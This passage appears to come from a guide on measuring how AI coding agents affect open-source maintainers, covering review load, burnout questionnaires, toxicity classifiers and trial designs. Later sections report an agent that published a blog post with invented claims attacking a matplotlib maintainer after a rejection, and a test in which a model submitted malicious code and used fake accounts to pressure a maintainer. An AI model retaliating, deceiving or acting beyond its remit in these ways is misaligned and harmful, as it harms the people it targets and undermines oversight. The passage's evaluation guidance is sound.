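When reviewers haven't kept diaries, researchers tend to estimate their effort from the traces they leave. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, studied 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people who used coding agents. They measured experience as a person's total commits divided by the age of their GitHub account, and used this measure to split the group in half. Pull requests from the less experienced half drew 4.52 times as many review comments. They also contained 2.15 times as many commits, changed 1.47 times as many files,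 and had a 31 percent lower acceptance rate.

The ratio for comments is large partly because the averages are small. For routine upkeep, pull requests averaged 0.86 comments in the less experienced half and 0.13 in the more experienced half, a difference of less than one comment. Both halves used agents, so the study compares two groups of agent users and doesn't show what agents add. The measure of experience also rises with activity on GitHub, so an experienced developer who works mostly in private would count as less experienced. Some of the more active people may also have been working on their own projects, where nobody else needed to comment.

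Asdaque and colleagues also report that pull requests from the less experienced half took 5.16 times as long to go from opening to merging. This includes time spent waiting for review, though one passage describes it as time that reviewers spent evaluating the work. A pull request can stay open for three days and take only ten minutes of anyone's attention. In the worked example, the agent makes everybody wait longer without adding to the time spent reviewing a person's code.

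Surveys measure reviewers' experience more directly. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people from 31 countries with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed at least 20 AI-written pull requests. Since such work became common in their projects, 77.8 percent reported more pull requests needing review, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI-generated work from newcomers was a major problem for 25.9 percent and a minor one for another 34.8 percent.

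Most respondents had changed how they decide what to review:

- 66.5 percent wanted automatic tests to pass before they looked at an AI-written pull request.
- 56.9 percent wanted a clear description of what it was for.
- 41.8 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.
- 13.4 percent now reviewed AI-written work last.
- 19.2 percent applied the same criteria whoever had written the code.

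Requirements like these move some of the work back to the submitter. They also affect any measurement that begins while reviewers are adopting them, because reviewers who turn away vague submissions will record fewer minutes per pull request even if the submissions are no better. The evaluator should note when reviewers adopt such a rule, as with any other policy change.

Rahman and colleagues call the work left to reviewers "reviewability debt". It builds up when a pull request looks finished but nobody has explained its purpose, checked it properly or taken responsibility for it. One respondent described a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of 128 people who gave usable answers about differences in effort, 57 percent said or implied that they put more effort into a review when the contributor had visibly worked hard. Some wrote shorter, blunter comments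 on AI-written code and no longer tried to teach, which takes less time but gives newcomers less help.

The survey can't supply a figure for hours. It relied on respondents' memory, its questions didn't form a validated scale, and people who feel strongly about AI may have been more willing to answer. It also asked about human-written code before AI-written code, which may have exaggerated the difference between them. Only 12.6 percent said they would close a suspected drive-by contribution from a newcomer because it looked like unedited AI output, even though many projects threaten in their policies to close such contributions. Rahman and colleagues suggest respondents may have wanted to appear fair.

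### Reviews that become thinner

Overloaded reviewers can let pull requests pile up, or they can spend less time on each one, in which case no backlog appears. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers at a software company spent less time on each pull request. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The study analyzed 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

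The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while its number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while about half were still approved without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. So although the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the hours spent reviewing may have grown much less, and measuring that growth would require reviewers to keep diaries.

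The company got little warning from its usual measures. The merge rate stayed roughly level, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain.

After June 2025, pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The labels weren't random, so AI may have written a different kind of code. The study also covers only one company, which had generous AI budgets and paid its reviewers, whereas volunteers in the same position could stop reviewing.

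He and colleagues saw the decline in human review because they separated people from bots, which accounted for about 38 percent of the review records and half of the comments. They identified bots from account names and from habits such as repeating the same template, and checked unclear cases by hand. They defined a pull request's first review as the first review or comment by a person other than its author. A project that gives an agent permission to review should also track the share of human reviews that contain a comment.

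### How the work is spread

A project can have enough reviewing time in total and still overload one reviewer. Suppose four people each contribute 5 of the 20 hours in the worked example and share the human pull requests equally, which gives each of them 4.2 hours of work. The agent then submits five pull requests a week, all in a part of the code that only one of the four understands. The total comes to 19.2 hours, just within capacity, but that reviewer has 6.7 hours of work and only 5 hours to do it.

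The work of reviewing an agent's code often falls on one person. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 25,264 agent-written pull requests in 2,361 popular projects from May to July 2025. In 78.9 percent of those pull requests, one developer both reviewed and edited the agent's code, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. Including pull requests that one person reviewed without editing brings the figure close to 90 percent.

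This is more worrying when an agent sends work to a maintainer who didn't request it than when a developer asked for the code and checks it as part of their own work. The typical project had one or two agent-written pull requests in the three months, but projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 because a few of them used agents heavily. Even in small projects with more than 30 agent-written pull requests, a single reviewer handled most of them.

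Merge rates would not reveal the problem. Raida told Help Net Security that projects merged 81.2 percent of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3 percent of those that several people handled. An evaluator should therefore report the busiest reviewer's share of the reviews and of the hours recorded in the diaries. The evaluator can also use the survey to find out who answers questions in chat, sorts new issues or deals with complaints, since a count of formal reviews leaves out this work.

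### An AI reviewer that came with more work

Some projects let an agent review code, hoping to relieve their maintainers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) tested whether this works with Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. The tool comments on a pull request and suggests changes, but a maintainer still decides whether to merge the pull request.

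The study covers 3,937 projects written mainly in Python and about 975,000 pull requests. Xu and colleagues followed 689 maintainers who began using the tool and 1,902 who did not, from March 2024 to February 2026. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change after adopting the tool with the change over the same months among maintainers who had not adopted it. They left out each adopter's first pull request with a Copilot review.

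| Outcome | Estimated change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Review comments per pull request | Up 14% |
| Pull requests a maintainer reviewed | Up 10% |
| Those written by people | Up 8% |
| Those written by bots | Up 5% |
| Lines added per human pull request | Down 14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | Down 34% |
| Lines added per bot pull request | Up 4% |

So maintainers who adopted the tool had more to review. The 95 percent interval for the 10 percent rise runs from about 3 to 19 percent. In the worked example, a 10 percent rise would increase reviewers' load from 83 to 92 percent of their time and more than double the average wait. The increase in comments is harder to interpret because the count may include Copilot's own comments, which somebody still has to read even though they are not human work.

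The averages also don't show how submissions changed over time. Submissions from people jumped in the first month after adoption, soon returned to their earlier level and then fell below those of the comparison group. Submissions from bots kept rising. A trial that ended after a month would have recorded the rise in submissions from people and missed the decline.

Xu and colleagues also measured how quickly pull requests merged, using a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups' open pull requests merge at any given moment. The baseline was pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed. Human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed merged at a rate 4.2 percent higher (a hazard ratio of 1.042), while bot pull requests that it had reviewed merged at a rate 21.5 percent lower (0.785). A second model accounted for size and combined human and bot pull requests. In that model, the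 ratio for Copilot-reviewed pull requests was 1.157 at average size and fell by about 2 percent each time the number of added lines doubled.

The ratio for bots doesn't show that Copilot's reviews slowed their pull requests down. The baseline includes pull requests from people, and bots' may merge more slowly anyway, which could explain part of the gap. A fairer test would compare bot pull requests that Copilot reviewed with those it didn't. None of these ratios measures effort, since a pull request that merges quickly can still take a maintainer an hour of hard work, and one that merges slowly may need only a few minutes.

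The larger problem is that maintainers chose whether to use the tool. Those who expected a surge in submissions had the most reason to turn it on, so the surge would look like an effect of the tool. The researchers also ran a check that allowed for maintainers switching the tool on and off. Its estimate for human submissions was 0.216 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.234, too imprecise to confirm a rise.

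The study also provides little evidence about AI agents as authors. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, such as opening a pull request whenever a software component needed updating. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to AI agents, and they made 1.7 percent of all the pull requests. The study classified each pull request by the type of account that submitted it, so an unknown share of the "human" ones contained AI-written code. The results do support a warning that projects considering an AI reviewer should measure how many submissions arrive after they adopt it, as well as how fast each one gets a response.

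### Measuring burnout

Long hours and unpleasant reviews may eventually exhaust people, and no count of pull requests shows when that has happened. According to *BurnRiSc* (2026), a study of whether public records can be used to estimate burnout, CHAOSS defines its burnout metric entirely through surveys and interviews, unlike most of its other metrics. Researchers in medicine and psychology have developed several questionnaires that a project could use:

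- The Maslach Burnout Inventory is the most widely used. *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?* describes its general version, which has 16 questions about exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness at work. It is a commercial product, and *Burnout syndrome in healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that researchers don't agree on what score counts as burnout.
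- The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory is free and covers exhaustion and disengagement. Researchers have used it with workers as different as teachers, bus drivers and airline pilots.
- The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory is also free. It has separate parts for exhaustion in general, exhaustion from work and exhaustion from dealing with clients.
- The Burnout Assessment Tool is another option. *Psychometric validity of the Shirom-Melamed Burnout Measure and the Burnout Assessment Tool*, a systematic review, rated it sufficient on most of the properties it examined.

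Some of these instruments are better validated than others. In 98 studies of the Maslach inventory, answers to the exhaustion questions were consistent with one another, averaging 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other two parts averaged 0.71 and 0.76. But consistent answers don't prove that the questions cover burnout properly. *Can the different versions of the Shirom-Melamed Burnout Measure be used* notes that reviewers found only very low-quality evidence that the Maslach inventory's questions do. *Burnout syndrome among medical students in Kazakhstan* cites a review by Shoman and colleagues that found good evidence for the Copenhagen inventory and, to a lesser extent, the Oldenburg one.

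A trial needs a questionnaire whose score changes when people's condition does, but there is little evidence that questionnaires do this. The review that favored the Burnout Assessment Tool could not determine whether the tool's scores respond to change. If maintainers' scores stay level during a trial, the agent may have done no harm, or the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect the harm.

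The work section of the Copenhagen inventory doesn't suit many volunteer maintainers, because it asks about exhaustion from paid employment, which for them is a different job. The general section applies to anyone, but a high score could come from that job, an illness or a new baby. Changing "work" to "this project" would make the questions more relevant, but the evidence for the original wording would no longer fully apply. For most projects, the Oldenburg inventory or the general section of the Copenhagen one is a reasonable choice, along with a direct question about whether reviewing for the project has become more or less tiring.

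Project records can help identify whom to ask about workload, but they can't show whether someone is overloaded. Someone who commits code at 2 a.m. may be overworked or may prefer to work at night. A maintainer who becomes inactive may be on vacation, and one who reviews steadily may be close to quitting. *BurnRiSc* examines whether public traces can approximate the results of a validated questionnaire. Even if they can, agents that act through a maintainer's account would complicate the estimate.

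Most projects also have too few maintainers for a statistical test. With five respondents, one person's bad month can move the average, and colleagues may guess whose answers are whose. Someone outside the project should collect the answers, keep participation voluntary and track each person's score over time rather than the average. The evaluator should also contact anyone who stops responding, since the most exhausted people may be the least willing to fill in another form.

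## Measuring tone and rare serious conduct

Exhausted reviewers may become curt long before they leave, and newcomers are likely to notice. To find out whether an agent has changed how people treat one another, an evaluator has to measure three kinds of tone separately:

- The agent's tone toward people, for example when it turns down a newcomer's work.
- People's tone toward the agent, which may be impatient or joking.
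- People's tone toward each other after the agent arrives. This is the effect on the community.

The tone of an agent's messages, of people's messages to the agent, and of people's messages to each other can change in different directions. An agent may be polite in every message while maintainers, who now often suspect AI involvement, become curt with newcomers. People may swear at an agent without hurting anyone, although a newcomer who reads the exchange could still find the project unfriendly. An average over all comments would hide these differences, and an agent that posts many polite comments would raise the average even if people's tone stayed the same.

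Somebody therefore has to record whom each comment addresses. Software can do this when the writer types a person's name after an @ sign, but otherwise it usually takes a human reader.

### What counts as toxic

Ferreira and Cheng (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, began the study of incivility in open source with code review discussions, focusing on personal attacks and needless disrespect. Later work more often uses the word "toxicity". Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, call a conversation toxic if it contains rude, dismissive, mocking or hostile language that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. Harsh criticism of code doesn't count if it stays professional. This distinction matters because people often aimed their remarks at individuals and not at the code, according to their account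 of a 2022 study of 100 toxic issues by Miller and others.

Rahman and colleagues labeled 124,757 conversations from 340 projects between January 2024 and January 2025. A small language model first labeled each conversation and scored it on eight features, such as whether the discussion grew more tense. A second program, trained on 898 conversations that people had labeled, used the scores to pick out 1,874 conversations that the model had probably mislabeled. Two researchers read those and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The final count was 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76 percent.

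Raters often disagree about tone, and when toxicity is this rare, the percentage of cases on which they agree says little. Two raters who each called 1 percent of comments toxic at random would agree 98 percent of the time. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two researchers reached 0.78 on 200 of the difficult conversations and 0.98 on 500 conversations that the second program had not picked out.

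The reading took about 16 hours, or half a minute per conversation. A project with 200 conversations a month could have two people read all of them in under two hours each, without a classifier. As with judgments of newcomers' good faith, the raters should not see the dates. But at the average rate, such a project would have only one or two toxic conversations a month, too few to show a change. Even across all 340 projects, the monthly rate varied between 0.62 and 1.08 percent.

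Milder signs are more common and come earlier. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) looks for the "derailment point", the comment at which a productive discussion turns negative, before anyone has written something toxic. Raters can count these points, along with sarcasm, impatience and refusals to engage. They can also count thanks and encouragement, which may disappear without anyone becoming rude.

The toxicity rate also depends on who takes part in the conversations. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 0.21 percent of conversations were toxic when all the comments came from insiders, meaning people who had contributed to the project or belonged to it. The figure was 1.12 percent when insiders wrote 40 to 60 percent of the comments and outsiders wrote the rest. If an agent takes over the project's conversations with outsiders, toxicity may fall even though people treat each other no better than before.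 An evaluator should compare conversations among insiders with earlier conversations among insiders, and do the same for those that include outsiders.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A large project will probably need software to find toxic comments, but general-purpose models can be poor at this. When Rahman and colleagues tested a 120-billion-parameter model on the 898 labeled conversations, it classified all 696 non-toxic ones correctly but missed half of the 202 toxic ones. ToxiShield, a detector built for software discussions, often flagged isolated frustration as toxic.

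Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-toxic comments that it leaves alone. Suppose a classifier has 80 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, and flags 3 percent of a project's comments. Out of 10,000 comments, the numbers would be about these:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
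| Flagged | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,675 | 9,700 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Only about 1.3 percent of the comments are toxic, and about two-thirds of the flags are false. The classifier is wrong about just 2 percent of harmless comments, but there are so many harmless comments that its mistakes outnumber its correct flags. The correction is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

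= (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 0.013

The result depends heavily on the specificity. A specificity of 97.5 percent would imply a true rate of 0.6 percent, while 98.5 percent would imply 1.9 percent. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 hand-labeled harmless comments.

False flags on this scale occur in practice. In *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of toxicity in bug reports, automatic detectors flagged 203 discussions, but human raters confirmed only 81 as toxic.

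ToxiCR, a classifier made for code review, has done much better. Its developers trained it on 19,651 labeled review comments, according to *ToxiSpanSE* (2023). In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) ran it on 101.5 million pull request comments from 2,828 projects. It flagged 0.74 percent, and of the 600 flags they checked by hand, 532 (88.7 percent) were correct. A second way to correct the count is to multiply the flagged rate by the share of flags that are correct and divide by the sensitivity. With ToxiCR's reported sensitivity of 87 percent, that is 0.74 × 0.887 / 0.87, or about 0.75 percent, so the false flags and the misses almost cancel out. An evaluator can't reuse the 0.887 for another project, because the share of correct flags falls where toxicity is rarer.

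People also have to read a sample of what the classifier did not flag, as in an audit of agent labels. Rahman and colleagues read 4,800 conversations that their method had passed as harmless and found that four were toxic. At that rate, the method would have missed about 100 toxic conversations in the rest of the collection, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 28 to 260, compared with the 946 they had found.

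An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether tone has changed has an easier task, because false flags largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if the classifier's error rates stay the same. In the example, the flagged rate moves by 0.78 percentage points for each point of real change. However, the proportional change in the flagged rate understates the proportional change in the true rate. If the flagged rate rises from 3 to 3.5 percent, it has grown by a sixth, but the true rate has grown by half, from about 1.3 to 1.9 percent.

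The error rates may change once an agent arrives. ToxiCR's training comments date from before coding agents were common, and agents have their own habits of phrasing. Suppose people write 1,000 comments and the classifier flags 3 percent. An agent then adds 1,000 harmless comments, and the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of those. The overall rate rises to 4 percent, although the people have not changed how they write.

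Leaving out the agent's comments removes that problem, but the classifier may still misread people's replies to the agent. "Go home, you're drunk" would be an insult to a colleague but may be a joke when said to an agent. People's messages to each other can also change if they start using AI tools to write them. To check whether the classifier works equally well in each case, the evaluator should hand-label random samples from four groups: people writing to people before the agent arrived, people writing to people afterward, people writing to the agent, and the agent writing to people. If the classifier's sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, the evaluator should correct each group's results using the rates measured for that group before comparing them. If the samples are too small to tell, the project should rely on human ratings.

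### How people talk to agents

Research on tone toward agents is recent and mostly uses classifiers. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) applied a general-purpose emotion model to review comments on agents' and people's pull requests in Python projects. Reviewers were more neutral or positive toward the agents' work than toward people's, according to a summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

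This is some evidence against the fear that reviewers vent at agents, but calm comments can also come from people who don't care. A reviewer who expects a newcomer to become a colleague may show both more annoyance and more warmth. Many comments to agents are also just instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates comments that steer an agent from those about automation and from other human review. A tone study should do the same, because "fix the failing test" is a normal instruction to a program but would be brusque if written to a volunteer. If reviewers start writing to newcomers the way they write to the agent, the ratings of conversations between people will show it.

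### Silence

People who are fed up may say nothing, and no classifier will flag that. A project can even look friendlier because people comment less. If monthly comments fall from 1,000, with 10 toxic, to 400, with 2 toxic, the toxic share halves from 1% to 0.5%, but people are also writing 60% fewer comments.

An evaluator can measure silence by counting questions that no person answers within a fixed time, the number of turns in exchanges between two people, and the share of newcomers who get a reply from a human member. Suppose people answered 80 of 100 questions a month before the agent arrived. Afterward, the agent answers all 100 and people answer 35. Unanswered questions have fallen from 20 to none, but questions that no person answered have risen from 20 to 65. Many of those 65 may not have needed a person, so the evaluator should ask a sample of the people who posted them whether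 theirs did.

Developers often don't respond to an agent's comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 review comments that agents had left in 342 Python projects. Developers left 15,652 of them unresolved and replied to only 1,056 of those, about 7 percent. In a sample of the replies, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. Ignoring a mistaken program is not rude, so these figures are mainly useful as a reminder that replies come from an unusual minority and that developers gave no reason for leaving the other 93 percent unresolved.

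Some studies exclude cases in which no person commented. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts with 11,048 closed pull requests by agents and drops 1,249 for this reason. That makes sense for a study of people's reasons, but an evaluator who did the same would miss the one case in nine that drew no human comment.

A lack of comments also has to be judged against a baseline. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a comparison of closed pull requests in which people intervened less often in those written by agents. In the same comparison, the median pull request had no comments on specific lines of code, whether an agent or a person had written it. A month with few comments may therefore be normal, and if comments drop after a project installs an AI reviewer, only a comparison with similar projects can show whether the reviewer caused the drop.

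### An experiment with 90 pull requests

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects*, Sabău (2026) tested how maintainers respond to agents. Between January and March 2026, Sabău had GitHub Copilot write 90 pull requests for 45 projects, each addressing an issue that the project had marked as suitable for newcomers. Sabău checked the code before submitting it and passed any feedback to the agent.

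| Where the pull requests went | Submitted | Merged | No activity for 30 days | Closed by a maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects set up for AI agents, AI use disclosed | 30 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Other projects, AI use disclosed | 30 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Other projects, AI use not disclosed | 30 | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Maintainers merged 45 of the 90 pull requests and turned down 16. The other 29 lapsed into silence. (Sabău's breakdown of the last group lists 8 that lapsed, but the thesis's totals allow only 7.) The typical pull request received one human comment, and bots wrote 46 percent of all comments. Projects that were set up for agents were the least responsive, perhaps because they were busier. They averaged about 1,500 pull requests over the period Sabău examined, compared with about 500 in the other projects, but with so few projects the difference was not statistically significant.

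Open hostility to AI was uncommon. Sabău and a second rater sorted the human comments into eight themes, initially agreeing on 74 percent of the labels. Most comments concerned code quality and correctness or routine matters such as failing tests. Distrust of AI came up in 13 of the 68 pull requests analyzed for themes. Disclosing the use of AI seemed to make no difference to acceptance, but each group had only 30 pull requests, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 22 percentage points lower to 28 higher.

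In two of the rejections, a maintainer had asked several questions about design decisions, and the agent responded only by changing the code. The maintainer closed both pull requests, explaining that code alone was not helpful and that the questions remained unanswered. A tone classifier would not have flagged the agent's side of the conversation, because the agent had written almost nothing.

Sabău suggests that agents may not get the patience maintainers show to human newcomers. The experiment can't establish that, because it had no pull requests by people for comparison, and some projects may be slow to respond to everyone.

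### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Averages describe an agent's ordinary behavior, but a single serious act can matter more than a thousand polite comments. The best-documented example comes from matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts.

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib to make a small piece of code faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The issue that the pull request addressed had the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code.

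The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it searched through his contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice and posted a link to the article in the pull request discussion. It later apologized there and on its blog, and kept sending code to other projects.

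Shambaugh had a reason for his decision unrelated to the quality of the code. He had found the possible speedup himself and, as he explains in a follow-up, spent longer writing it up as a task for beginners than it would have taken to make the change. Teaching an agent would have wasted that effort. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, but nobody outside can verify the operator's account. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions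 and not to back down if it was right. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running for six days afterward. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a person was pretending to be an agent. He found that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of activity that continued day and night, which supports the first explanation.

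A typical trial's measures would have recorded very little of this. One pull request was open briefly, and closing it was routine. The attack appeared on a website outside the project's control, so a classifier run on matplotlib's discussions would have picked up only the link. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply, and a review diary would not include that time. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its blog rather than his account.

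An evaluator should list and check every place where an agent can publish, including blogs, email and other projects. Before the trial, the project should write down which acts count as serious, such as attacking a named person, revealing private information, threatening someone or using a false identity. People should read and describe each of these events individually, because adding them to a tone score would hide them. One attack among 1,000 comments would move the score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

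An agent can also use deception to pressure a maintainer. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found no real-world harm.

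### What a clean record rules out

Most trials will end without any serious event. That doesn't mean the risk is zero. If each interaction has the same chance p of going badly wrong, and the interactions are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n interactions is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

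(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 interactions without a serious event, the true rate of such events could still be about 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would have no serious events in 300 interactions about one time in twenty. Statisticians call this estimate, three divided by the number of interactions, the rule of three.

| Interactions with no serious event | Highest rate still plausible | Events that rate would produce in 10,000 interactions |
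|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The count must include only interactions that could have led to the event. MJ Rathbun's attack, for example, followed a rejection. If a trial has 300 interactions but maintainers reject the agent's work in only 30 of them, a record with no attacks is still consistent with an attack rate of up to 10 percent after a rejection. A trial in which maintainers accept nearly everything gives almost no information about how the agent responds to rejection.

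The rule also assumes that the evaluator would notice every serious event. If the evaluator would find only half of them, the limit doubles, to 2 percent after 300 interactions. Interactions with the same few people, or on the same kind of task, provide less evidence than the same number of varied interactions. The count should start again when the operator changes the model or its instructions. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so even a long clean record for that account would have provided little evidence about the model running on a given day.

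Staged tests can provide difficult situations faster than ordinary work. In the cybersecurity test, which deliberately left some safety filters off, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. That is 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 percent. If every run had carried the same risk, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 43 percent chance of seeing no such action. The rate doesn't carry over to an agent that fixes bugs with its safeguards on, but it shows that a short test can easily miss conduct that isn't very rare.

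Asking an agent how it would behave cannot replace such tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in simulated replays of the incident, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A project can stage milder versions of the incident for its own agent on a private copy of its code, with staff or willing volunteers who reject good work, ask awkward questions or reply rudely. The agent must have no way to reach anyone outside the test.

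## Comparing a community with and without the agent

A staged test can show how an agent behaves when someone rejects its work. To measure its effect on a real community, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, because newcomers, reviewers and conversations change for many reasons. That estimate requires a comparison, whose strength depends mainly on how the agent is assigned. Random assignment means that, apart from the agent, the groups differ only by chance, but if maintainers choose where it works, their reasons for choosing may also explain the results.

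The six designs below run roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Comparison | What has to be true | Suitable use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw lots for each issue, question or pull request | What happens to one item doesn't affect the others | Testing two wordings of an agent's reply | The agent's work occupies reviewers who also handle the comparison items |
| Draw lots for whole projects | The projects share few people, and there are enough of them for luck to even out | An organization that hosts dozens of projects | There are only a few projects, and one has an unusual year |
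| Switch the agent on and off, in random order | Its effects fade before the next period | Waiting times and tone | A backlog or a discouraged newcomer carries over into the next period |
| Start the agent at different times in different projects | The start dates have nothing to do with how the projects are doing | A rollout that will reach every project anyway | The keenest projects go first |
| Match adopters with similar projects and compare the changes (difference-in-differences) | Both groups would have changed equally without the agent | Projects that have already adopted an agent | Projects adopt because they expect more work |
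| Compare the same projects before and after | Past trends would have continued | An early warning when nothing better is available | Something else changed at the same time |

The order is only rough because the first design can mislead badly when the items compete for the same people.

### Drawing lots within a community

In 2016 J. Nathan Matias, a doctoral student at MIT, worked with the moderators of r/science, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, to test whether displaying the forum's rules changed how newcomers behaved. For 29 days, software randomly chose which discussions would open with a short message. The message listed what moderators remove, such as jokes and abuse, and said that the forum had 1,200 moderators. The moderators altered the forum's display to hide from themselves which discussions carried the message, so they couldn't judge comments there differently.

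The final results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. According to the summary in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016), the message increased newcomers' comments by 70 percent on average across 2,190 discussions and raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules by about 8 percentage points. *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, in Pacific Standard, reports that this chance was 52.5 percent without the message.

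Together, the two changes could mean more work for moderators. For every 100 comments that newcomers post without the message, moderators would remove about 48. With the message, newcomers would post 170 and moderators would remove about 39 percent of them, or roughly 66. In an earlier report, Matias (2016) estimated that total comment removals rose by 36.1 percent in ordinary discussions. That figure includes removals by software, so it doesn't measure how much more time people spent moderating.

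The earlier report also found that the message reduced newcomers' comments by about 65 percent in 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists. Matias had not planned this analysis, the sample was small, and the message in those sessions was longer and worded differently. Still, the result is a reason to randomize separately within each kind of conversation, as this experiment did. An agent that helps newcomers in a support forum might discourage them in code review, and an average over the two could hide both effects.

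The experiment measured how many newcomers spoke up and how many comments moderators removed. It did not establish whether the newcomers came back.

### When the agent also affects the comparison group

Assigning discussions at random suited r/science because a message at the top of one discussion probably has little effect on the next. But in code review the same few people handle everything, so the agent can also change the comparison group, which researchers call spillover.

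In the project from the review-load example, suppose the maintainers draw lots to decide which issues the agent may work on, leaving the rest for comparison. The agent submits five pull requests a week in addition to people's 25, and the average wait for a review rises from 1.2 to 5.1 days. Because every pull request joins the same queue, people working on the comparison issues also wait 5.1 days. The evaluator finds no difference between the groups and concludes that the agent doesn't lengthen waits, when it has more than quadrupled them. If reviewers gave the comparison issues some priority, a difference would appear, but it would still understate the agent's effect.

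Spillover can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose an agent answers questions from a random half of newcomers, and volunteers stop checking the forum because they assume it is answering everyone. The other half then get slower answers than newcomers did before the trial. The newcomers the agent answers seem well served by comparison, even if they would have done just as well with the volunteers' help before the trial.

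A trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, used a design that can detect spillover. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI agent that gave peer reviewers private feedback on vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. The trial randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups. The agent was to comment on none of a paper's reviews in the first group, a random half in the second and all in the third.

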